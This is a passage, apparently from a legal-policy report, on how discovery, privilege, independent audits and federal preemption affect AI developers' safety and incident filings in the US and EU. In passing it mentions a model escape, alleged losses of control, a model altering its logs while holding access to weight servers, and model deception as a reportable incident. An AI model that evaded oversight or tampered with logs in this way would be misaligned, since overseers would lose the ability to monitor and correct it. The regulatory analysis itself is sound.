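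Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented in part, warned that judges would favour their own country's procedures. He wanted them to try the treaty first in most cases and to ask at the outset whether the two laws really conflict. The OpenAI case gives his warning some support. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* quotes former magistrate judge James Francis, who explains that discovery rules balance costs and benefits in economic terms and that asking how much a privacy right is worth is "a very odd question".

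A developer that can't comply with a discovery order because of foreign law may still escape the harshest sanctions. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a company tried in good faith to get Swiss permission to release bank records and failed. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have dismissed the company's case for failing to produce them. The same approach could help a Chinese developer that asks Beijing for permission to release its safety tests and doesn't get it, but the judge could still impose lesser sanctions.

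### Giving a privileged document to a regulator

A developer's lawyers might write a memo on whether a model's escape broke the law. If the developer attaches the memo to its report to Cal OES, a plaintiff will argue that the developer has waived privilege. The developer will want the court to accept "selective waiver", under which a company can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else.

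One federal appeals court has accepted that a company can give a privileged document to a regulator without losing the privilege against others. In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), a customer accused a metal company of bribing the customer's purchasing staff. The company's outside lawyers had investigated and written a report, which the company gave to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under subpoena. The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota down to Arkansas, held that the company had waived privilege only towards the SEC. It feared that otherwise companies would stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate them.

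Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver has rejected it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did so in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators had asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of his files. He handed over the files under a subpoena he had requested himself, and the prosecutors promised not to pass them on. When DC Comics demanded the same files, the court held that he had waived privilege despite the promise. The court reasoned that selective waiver would do little to encourage clients to speak openly to their lawyers, which is the purpose of privilege. Congress had also considered selective waiver and declined to adopt it.

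A developer based in San Francisco should therefore assume that anything it volunteers to a regulator can reach a plaintiff. California's state courts have taken a similar view. The federal appeals court in New York refused in 1993 to rule out selective waiver in every case, leaving room for companies that first sign a confidentiality agreement with the agency.

A company doesn't normally waive privilege when the government forces it to disclose a document over its objection. The AI reporting laws require facts and short explanations, but none requires a developer to file its lawyers' advice, so a developer that attaches the advice discloses it voluntarily. A US judge could easily call a company's answer to one of the Commission's "simple" requests for information from August voluntary too, if the company may face no penalty for staying silent the first time.

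A developer can also lose privilege through its own defence. If California accuses it of making a misleading statement and it argues that it acted in good faith because its lawyers had checked the wording, the Attorney General can ask to see what the lawyers wrote. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York ruled that a defendant could not testify that he thought his conduct was legal without exposing his lawyer's advice.

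### Incident reports with several readers

A report explaining what went wrong is the most useful kind for a plaintiff. Companies often have a law firm commission it, hoping for work-product protection. Capital One, an American bank, tried this after it discovered a data breach in July 2019. Its law firm hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate, and the bank's customers sued.

The court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *District Court Finds Cybersecurity Forensics Report Is Not Protected Work Product* explains that the test was whether the bank would have obtained a report in essentially the same form without a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for nearly the same services and paid for the work as a "business critical" expense. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, an outside accountant and four regulators.

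Sharing the report did not automatically waive protection. But according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, the magistrate judge treated the sharing as evidence that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons. The district court upheld the order on 25 June 2020 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report*, 2020).

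A single AI incident report written for five authorities would almost certainly fail this test. The developer writes it because the law requires it, so it would exist in the same form even if nobody sued. The EU Code's final report carries the most risk, since it must analyse the root cause and name the safeguards that failed.

Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* contrasts the Capital One ruling with two other American rulings, *Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) and *Experian* (2017), which took a more flexible view of privilege for investigations with both legal and business purposes. The more flexible rulings could protect a separate investigation that lawyers run to prepare a defence, but they offer much less protection for a report that goes straight to a regulator.

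### In-house lawyers in Europe

American privilege covers a company's own lawyers as well as outside firms, but in EU competition investigations the Commission can read in-house lawyers' advice. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). Commission officials had inspected a chemicals company's British offices and copied emails between a manager and the company's in-house competition lawyer. The court reasoned that an employed lawyer is not independent enough of the employer, even if he belongs to a national bar, as this one did.

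An earlier ruling limits the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in the EU and to advice connected with the company's defence. A memo from a New York law firm is therefore not formally protected from the Commission either. Both rulings were about competition law, but the Commission would probably apply them to the AI Act too, since it investigates under both laws with similar powers.

| Document | US plaintiff | European Commission |
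|---|---|---|
| Published framework and system card | Can read it | Can read it |
| Incident report to a state or the AI Office | Can usually obtain it | Can obtain it |
| Test results and activity logs | Can obtain relevant parts | Can obtain what it needs |
| Outside experts' report on the cause | Can obtain it unless the company commissioned it because of a lawsuit | Can probably obtain it |
| In-house lawyer's advice | Cannot normally obtain it | Can probably obtain it |
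| Advice from an independent EU lawyer on the company's defence | Cannot normally obtain it | Cannot obtain it |

The situation in the fifth row can also put privilege at risk in US lawsuits. If the Commission demands an in-house memo and the developer hands it over without objecting, a US plaintiff will argue that the developer waived privilege. The developer should object in writing and wait for a binding demand, so that it can later show it was compelled to produce the memo.

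### Public-records exemptions

California already exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, according to Counsel Stack's text. New York's exemption begins on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate text exempts the same kinds of document from article six of the Public Officers Law, the state's freedom-of-information statute. Both records laws cover requests that the public makes to the government. Neither exemption blocks a plaintiff's discovery demand, because that demand goes to the developer, which has its own copy.

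Other clauses don't shield safety documents from discovery. Both states must limit which officials see the internal-use summaries, but that duty doesn't bind a court. New York's Act gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over violations of the Act, but it preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law", so an injured person can still sue for negligence and ask for the reports as evidence. Another clause confirms that a large developer may blame someone else for the harm, which makes sense only if the legislature expected such lawsuits.

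The right to redact gives developers little protection in discovery, because both laws require them to keep the unredacted text. Plaintiffs can request that text, and a judge will often make the company provide it under a protective order that limits who can read it. Both states give trade secrets some protection, but a court can order their disclosure when the case requires it.

California has a separate rule that lets public agencies withhold information they received in confidence. It might stop a plaintiff from obtaining a report through Cal OES, but it would not excuse the developer from producing the report.

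Some federal laws limit how information given to government agencies can be used in lawsuits. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, no one may obtain a covered report in discovery or use it as evidence at trial, though the underlying records remain available. Under federal banking law, a bank that gives privileged material to a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor does not waive its privilege against anyone else. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no similar provisions.

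### Lawsuits about safety testing

Plaintiffs already base cases on how developers test their models. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to beat a competitor's launch. OpenAI denies responsibility. The parents need test schedules, results and any staff objections to prove this claim. One person's death is far below the states' threshold for catastrophic risk, but the same records may show how the company ran its other tests.

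Lawsuits on other subjects can also expose internal documents. In Elon Musk's case over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, his lawyers questioned the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, under oath in October 2025 about a 52-page memo Sutskever had written on Sam Altman's conduct.

California's case against OpenAI could give private plaintiffs access to more documents. A company harmed by one of the more than 80 alleged losses of control could sue and request everything OpenAI gave the investigators, rather than search for the documents from scratch. Judges don't always grant such requests in full, but OpenAI would have trouble arguing that documents it had already gathered were hard to collect.

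### Does discovery discourage candour?

Developers can argue that employees will write less if they expect plaintiffs to read it. Evidence from cybersecurity supports this argument. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than sixty professionals, found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report at all, to protect privilege. An AI company that did the same would learn less from its own failures.

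The opposing argument is that fear of disclosure makes companies act on the risks they find. Managers have a reason to respond to an engineer's written warning because it becomes damaging evidence if they ignore it. Discovery can also reveal far more than a regulator receives. A state incident report contains four short items, while a plaintiff can ask for the messages in which staff discussed an alarm and decided to carry on. Much of the public's knowledge of what tobacco companies understood about their products came from lawsuits.

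The cybersecurity evidence is persuasive for documents a company can choose not to write, such as a candid review after a near miss, but weaker for documents the law requires. A large developer has to assess risks from internal use under its own framework and can owe penalties if it doesn't, and a company that signed the Code has to analyse the causes of serious incidents. Those companies can still write bland documents, and a regulator may not notice.

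Discovery also puts pressure on a developer only after someone is harmed and sues, so it does little about near misses that nobody outside the company knows of. Regulators depend on developers to report those events candidly. There is therefore a good case for protecting the reports from use in lawsuits while leaving the underlying facts open to discovery, as Congress did for infrastructure companies in 2022. An injured person could still prove what happened from logs and witnesses.

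### Keeping facts and legal advice apart

Until a legislature does this, a developer can keep two sets of documents after an incident. The first is the core record behind its incident reports. Engineers should write this record in words the company would be comfortable showing a jury. The second is the lawyers' analysis of whether the incident meets each legal definition and who might sue, which should go only to the people who need the advice.

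When Capital One complained that the ruling against it was unworkable, the judge similarly suggested using different vendors, scopes of work or investigation teams, according to the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson. One team can find and fix the problem while another helps the lawyers prepare for litigation. Routing all the work through a law firm would be a mistake, because a judge may reject the privilege claim and the engineers may never learn from the findings.

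The state incident forms include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which makes it slightly awkward to keep facts separate from legal analysis. The developer should leave out its lawyers' reasoning and can answer in two sentences of fact, for example that the model altered its logs outside a test and had access to the servers holding model weights. In a doubtful case, it can add that it is reporting as a precaution and does not concede that the definition applies.

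The duty to preserve evidence needs planning too, because a company that reports a serious incident to five authorities can hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. It should immediately copy the relevant logs and store them separately from ordinary data. It should also record which conversations came from Europe. If a plaintiff asks the court to order the company to keep every log, the company can show the judge what it has kept and offer a sample of the rest.

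## Whether one independent audit can serve several laws

Developers write their own frameworks, system cards and incident reports, and readers mostly have to trust them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outsider to check some of this work. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for outside tests of models, while California and New York only require companies to describe the outside help they use. A developer can't hire one firm once and send the result to everyone, because checking a developer's work and testing its models are different jobs.

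### Checking a company and testing a model

A compliance audit examines what a company did. Suppose a company promises in its framework that three biologists will test each new model for its ability to help with weapons, and that a named executive will read their findings before release. The auditor asks for the biologists' report, the date the executive received it and the release date.

An evaluation tests what the model can do. The evaluator asks it biology questions, tries to get past its safeguards and estimates how much it would help an attacker.

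The audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that perfectly follows a weak framework passes even if its model is dangerous. If a company promised that an executive would read the findings before release, it breaks that promise by releasing the model a day before the executive reads them, even if the model is harmless.

### The Illinois audit

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. If Dunmore, the hypothetical developer with $300 million in revenue, earned $600 million in 2027, its duty would begin on 31 March 2028. A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

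Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, which covers the framework, release reports, summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. That section does not cover incident reporting, disclosure statements or whistleblower protection, so Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) slightly overstates the audit's scope when it describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The auditor will still see something of how the company handles incidents, because the framework must explain this and the company must follow its framework.

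The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report names the people who did the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest.

The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

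Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The usual grounds for redaction apply, so the company can't remove a finding just because it is embarrassing.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The objection is weak when a framework contains specific commitments, because the auditor can check dates and signatures. It is stronger when a framework is vague, though New York's requirement for detail should discourage vagueness.

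### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

Companies that signed the Code must already bring in independent outsiders to evaluate their models for systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation but does not say outsiders must do it, so a company that didn't sign, such as Meta, can argue that its own tests are enough.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company gives them much deeper access than customers get. They may see the model's written reasoning and internal calculations, and may test versions of it with the fewest safeguards. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, can do most of the audit with documents and interviews.

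Besides the exception for models similarly safe to one already assessed, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a company go ahead without an evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

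Illinois has no exception for a shortage of auditors, so a large developer that can't find one in 2028 risks a penalty.

### Descriptions without an audit

California requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". But a company that promises annual outside tests and skips one can owe a penalty for departing from its framework, even though neither law required the test.

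Illinois includes the same passage in its list of framework topics and requires the audit separately, so its legislature evidently didn't think an audit answered the question about outside risk assessment. A company that described only its Illinois auditor under this heading would poorly answer the same question in the California and New York laws.

### California's new laws on auditors

California passed two laws on outside checks in September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 sets up a system for recognising organisations that assess the risks of AI models. Neither law requires a developer to be audited.

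Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must describe the limits of their work in each report, including any evidence they could not get.

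It is unclear whether AB 1405 covers an Illinois audit. Auditors must list the Californian laws under which they work, which suggests that "state law" means California's. But an auditor who checks a framework for Illinois also examines controls that SB 53 requires. Another clause protects audits required by statutes that begin to operate before AB 1405's "effective dates". It may not protect the Illinois audit, which starts before the 2029 registration deadline but after AB 1405 takes effect in 2027. The legislature may also not have had other states' statutes in mind. A developer can avoid the question by choosing an auditor who will register.

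Someone who only tests what a model can do probably doesn't need to register. It is less clear whether someone who tests the safeguards does, because safeguards promised in a framework are arguably "systems" the company needs in order to comply with SB 53.

SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive describes them as assessing compliance with state law, which is closer to the work AB 1405 covers.

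The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An early version would have presumed in lawsuits that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The digest of the final law mentions no such presumption, so a developer that volunteers may gain credibility but probably no legal protection.

### What each engagement covers

| Requirement | Compliance audit | Model evaluation |
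|---|---|---|
| Illinois yearly audit (from 1 January 2028) | Covers it | Provides evidence only |
| Outside evaluation under the EU Code (binds signatories now) | Does not cover it | Covers it for the risks tested |
| Yearly framework assessment under the EU Code (binds signatories now) | Provides evidence that the company followed its framework | Provides evidence that the safeguards work |
| Framework passage on outside risk assessment (California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028) | Adds little | Gives the company something to describe |
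| Third-party role in the release report (California now, New York and Illinois from 2027) | Adds little | Covers it |

The schedules also differ. The Illinois audit is yearly, but a developer needs an evaluation in time for each new model's release, unless an exception applies. A company that releases four models in 2028 might need four evaluations and one audit.

An evaluation and an audit can share evidence. The Illinois auditor can use the evaluator's report to confirm that a promised test took place, and the company can use the auditor's findings in its yearly assessment for the EU.

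### Independence rules

In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. California has more rules: a registered auditor may not audit its own work or have any relationship likely to compromise its judgement. It can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months, and nobody working on the audit may seek a job there during the audit. Licensed accountants can meet these rules by following their profession's standards.

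Illinois is stricter in one respect, because its ban applies to a shareholding of any size. An accounting firm with a trivial shareholding in Google's parent company might pass California's test and fail Illinois's. But a firm that owns no shares in the developer and employs no one who recently worked there can satisfy both states.

California's ban on auditing one's own work makes it difficult for one firm to both test a developer's models and audit its compliance. A firm that ran the biology tests promised in a developer's framework would be judging its own assessment if it later audited compliance with that promise. Illinois doesn't expressly ban this, but the auditor would have to disclose the conflict in a report that the developer publishes. A developer should hire separate firms from the start, even though California's rule doesn't apply until 2029.

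### Notes and confidential material

The access rules come closer to a conflict. Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from copying or keeping any material, while California will require registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. An auditor covered by both laws could not accept such a ban without breaking California's rule.

This still isn't a true conflict, because Illinois allows those restrictions but doesn't require them. The developer can let the auditor keep enough information to support its findings, but not the most sensitive details, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

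An Illinois auditor may also need to read an EU evaluator's report, so the evaluator's contract should allow disclosure to the auditor as well as to regulators.

### A bad finding in one state

Suppose an Illinois auditor reports on 2 October 2028 that a developer released a model without an outside test it had promised in its framework. The developer must publish the report by 1 November. It doesn't have to send a copy to California or New York, but officials there can read it on the developer's website. If the same framework applies in all three states, each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $3 million in total for one missed test. A plaintiff could probably also obtain the unredacted report.

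The AI Office can read the published report as well, and a developer that signed the Code would have to reassess its framework early.

A developer can't avoid this knock-on liability by redacting the audit report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. Illinois would not require the developer to publish the report of a 2027 trial, so the developer could fix problems first. The trial would not excuse past breaches in California or New York, and a developer that learned of a breach could no longer claim in good faith that it had followed its framework. The trial is still worth doing, because without it a problem could continue for another year before an auditor found it.

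Findings from a test done for the EU can also matter under state law. If an outside evaluator found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the developer would have to include the result in its model report to the AI Office, but it might leave the result out of its public system card, reasoning that it had commissioned the test only for the EU. If the card called the risk low, a state attorney general could argue that the card was misleading.

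### Supply and cost

Illinois does not require any developer to have an audit before 2028, so there is no established price. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the work in time.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in API credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. An ordinary compliance audit should need much less computing than this investigation of what AI agents did.

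OpenAI gave METR those credits, and METR used them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Under Illinois's rule, free credits for the work itself probably aren't a financial interest, since a developer may pay its auditor. A group that relied on such gifts for much of its work could have trouble meeting California's broader test. An auditor would do better to charge a fee, buy its own computing and choose whose model to use.

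Auditors will also have to pay for California's registry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version. If 20 registered auditors covered that cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The final law may cost less to run, but fees near that level would shut out small research groups.

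Jeremy Kudon, who represents AI startups, told Illinois lawmakers that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. That is a weak argument against a duty that begins at $500 million in revenue, though Kudon expects more companies to reach that figure as AI grows. A more serious problem is that few companies need the audit, and an auditor with only five or six possible clients has a reason to keep them happy, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

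Demand for audits may soon grow. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September also calls for an external auditor, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If other states copied Illinois's audit clause, as Illinois copied much of California's law, one yearly compliance audit could serve them all. That audit would not be enough for a state that also asked auditors to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, because they would then have to test the model as well as read the files.

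## Federal law as a substitute for state compliance

Developers would have much less to file in the United States if one federal rule could replace several state ones. A state can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rule, or the federal government can displace state law without the state's consent. As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state frontier AI laws, and no state appeared to have accepted a federal standard. Developers must therefore comply with California's law now and with New York's and Illinois's from 1 January 2027.

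### How the equivalence clauses work

All three state laws have an equivalence clause. To see how California's works, suppose a federal agency required developers to report dangerous AI incidents to it within 48 hours.

Cal OES would first have to adopt a regulation designating the federal rule. Under Counsel Stack's text of SB 53, the rule must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The rule doesn't have to require developers to report to California. A 48-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, so the rule would probably qualify if it covered the same incidents.

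The developer would then declare to Cal OES that it intends to comply through the federal rule. From that point, California would treat the developer as meeting the state's reporting duty to the extent that it met the federal one, until the developer withdrew its declaration or Cal OES revoked the designation. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

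If a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule in place of California's, any breach of the federal rule would also violate California's law. New York has the same provision, which could leave a developer worse off. Suppose a developer reports an incident to both the federal agency and New York after 60 hours. It has missed the federal deadline but met New York's 72-hour limit. If it made the declaration, it has broken New York's law too.

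The New York State Senate text requires a developer that relies on a federal standard to send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it sends the original. The developer therefore saves only the work of completing New York's four-item form. A cautious developer might reasonably keep filing the form and never declare that it relies on the federal standard.

The breach clauses may also cover more than late reports, because they apply to any failure to comply with the designated federal law. If New York designated a federal statute that also required safety tests, a missed test could violate New York's law, even though New York requires no such test. The state might not be able to fine the developer, since its penalty clause lists particular failures and a missed federal test isn't clearly among them. New York could avoid the problem by designating only the statute's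 reporting section.

### The wider clause in Illinois

Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the state "shall" designate one or more federal standards that meet its conditions, whereas California and New York may choose whether to do so. This is more favorable to developers, but Illinois also sets stricter conditions for the federal standard. The Act sets no deadline, and the state can't designate a standard until a suitable one exists.

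| | California (binds now) | New York (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Required, on the agency's website |
| Incident reporting in the federal standard | Equivalent or stricter | Equivalent or stricter | Equivalent or stricter |
| Audits in the federal standard | Not needed | Not needed | Equivalent or stricter |
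| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| Breach of the federal standard | Violates state law | Violates state law | Violates state law |

The federal standard must require independent audits of both a developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. Illinois's audit doesn't cover the section on incident reporting, so the federal standard must go further than Illinois law in this respect. Davis Wright Tremaine slightly understates the condition by describing it as requiring audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's.

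In California and New York, a developer that relied on a federal standard would still need a framework, release reports and summaries of risk from internal use. In Illinois, a broad enough federal standard could replace those too, along with the yearly audit. Morrison Foerster reads the Illinois clause as excusing a developer only from the state requirements that correspond to the federal ones. That is the safer reading, because the Act treats a developer as compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. A developer should therefore keep filing its Illinois disclosure statement unless the federal standard also requires one.

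If all three states designated the same reporting rule and a developer declared in each of them, incident reports would go to three recipients instead of five. The developer would send one report to the federal agency, a copy to New York and a separate report to the EU's AI Office.

### No credit for other states or the EU

The three clauses cover only "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents", so California can't use its clause to accept a report that New York has received, even though both states define a critical safety incident in the same words. None of the clauses lets a state designate the EU's Code of Practice, although the Code requires far more detail about an incident than any state does.

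New York and Illinois also have clauses making their duties "cumulative" with duties under other law. These clauses stop a developer from arguing that filing in New York excuses it from filing elsewhere. They don't override the equivalence clauses, because a court would normally give effect to the more specific provision. If New York accepts a federal report as meeting its reporting duty, the cumulative-duties clause shouldn't require the developer to file a separate state report.

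The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill introduced in February 2026, contains a wider clause. It would treat a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. A developer with a similar safety protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

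That bill is also more generous to developers than SB 315 in other ways. It shields developers from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published and followed their safety protocol and published a report on the model. A legislature could adopt the recognition clause, which accepts another government's paperwork, without the liability shield.

The EU gives no automatic credit for complying with foreign law either. Meta, which didn't sign the Code, could offer its Californian framework as evidence of "alternative adequate means of compliance" with the AI Act. The Commission would judge the framework's contents and could ask about risks that Californian law leaves out, such as large-scale manipulation. Complying with SB 53 might therefore help Meta's case, but it wouldn't guarantee that the Commission accepts it.

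### Whether any federal standard qualifies

The states have little federal law they could designate as a substitute for their own reporting rules. Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models. The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents comes closest, but it covers attacks on companies that run critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover a model deceiving its developer inside the developer's own systems, which is one of the four events the states require developers to report.

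Shortly before 4 June 2026, President Trump also signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Reviewing a model before release serves a different purpose from reporting after something has gone wrong, so the order doesn't look like an equivalent standard.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a more interesting candidate for a federal substitute because the equivalence clauses accept guidance documents as well as binding law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce those promises in court.

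The accord's voluntary status would not disqualify it, since a guidance document need only "state" standards. But it would have to contain an incident-reporting standard as strict as the state's own, and promises about auditors and board committees are not such a standard. The states would also have to accept an agreement between a president and six companies as a federal guidance document, a term that normally means something an agency issues to explain its policy.

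On its own, the accord almost certainly fails to substitute for state compliance in all three states. Illinois could count the external auditor in the accord's favour, but only if the auditor had to examine risk assessments and incident reporting about as thoroughly as Illinois requires. A federal agency could make the accord an adequate substitute by issuing guidance that turned it into detailed standards, including reporting deadlines.

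Companies might not welcome that. If California designated the guidance and a company declared that it would rely on the guidance, breaking it would violate state law. A state attorney general might then enforce a promise that nobody can enforce today. A company could avoid this by not making a declaration.

### The executive order and the Justice Department

The federal government has also tried to displace state AI laws altogether. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

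Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order doesn't do so by itself, since an executive order gives instructions to federal officials. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law under existing preemption tests. A developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order could not use the order as a defence.

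The order can still have an effect without a court victory. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced the Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled. In a February letter, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent. It then died in the Senate, though the letter may not have been the only reason.

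In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC lacks the power to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its theory is harder to apply to the frontier laws. Colorado's original Act addressed AI systems that discriminate in decisions such as hiring, while the frontier laws mostly require companies to make disclosures and file reports. It is hard to see which federal scheme a duty to publish a safety framework would obstruct.

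### The bills in Congress

Congress could displace the state laws directly but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower version on 4 June 2026 in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the wording could cover all three.

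Developers would still have had federal duties. Roll Call describes a public framework much like the one the states require, and reports that state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards, so several states could have enforced the same rules against one company. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would also have needed an audit every six months, twice as often as Illinois will require, and could have owed up to $1 million per violation per day.

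The three-year limit would have made planning difficult, because both the freeze on state laws and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired unless Congress renewed them. Displacement stops a state from enforcing its law but doesn't repeal it, so if the federal law had started on 1 March 2027, the state duties would normally have returned on 1 March 2030. A company that had dismantled its state compliance process would then have had to rebuild it.

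Opponents objected that the draft would take power from states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft turned the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. A group of 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against many other state laws. The lawmakers' warning is plausible, because a rule about how a chatbot treats children could require a developer to change how it trains the chatbot, and a company could then call the rule a law on development.

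The draft's sponsors split it into smaller bills and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves room to argue that duties already in force, such as SB 53's, would survive.

The bill's emergency section also matters outside the United States. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A company in Anthropic's position in June could use the hearing to challenge an order cutting off foreign access to its models, although the government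 could still try to justify a similar restriction on other grounds.

The politics changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the ban on state duties with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only less protective state laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

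The FRONTIER Act had not become law by 4 December. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### What a federal floor would change

A federal floor would simplify a developer's work less than a ban on state rules would. If the federal law set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but New York's and Illinois's deadlines would probably stand because they are no weaker. A 24-hour federal deadline would replace all three.

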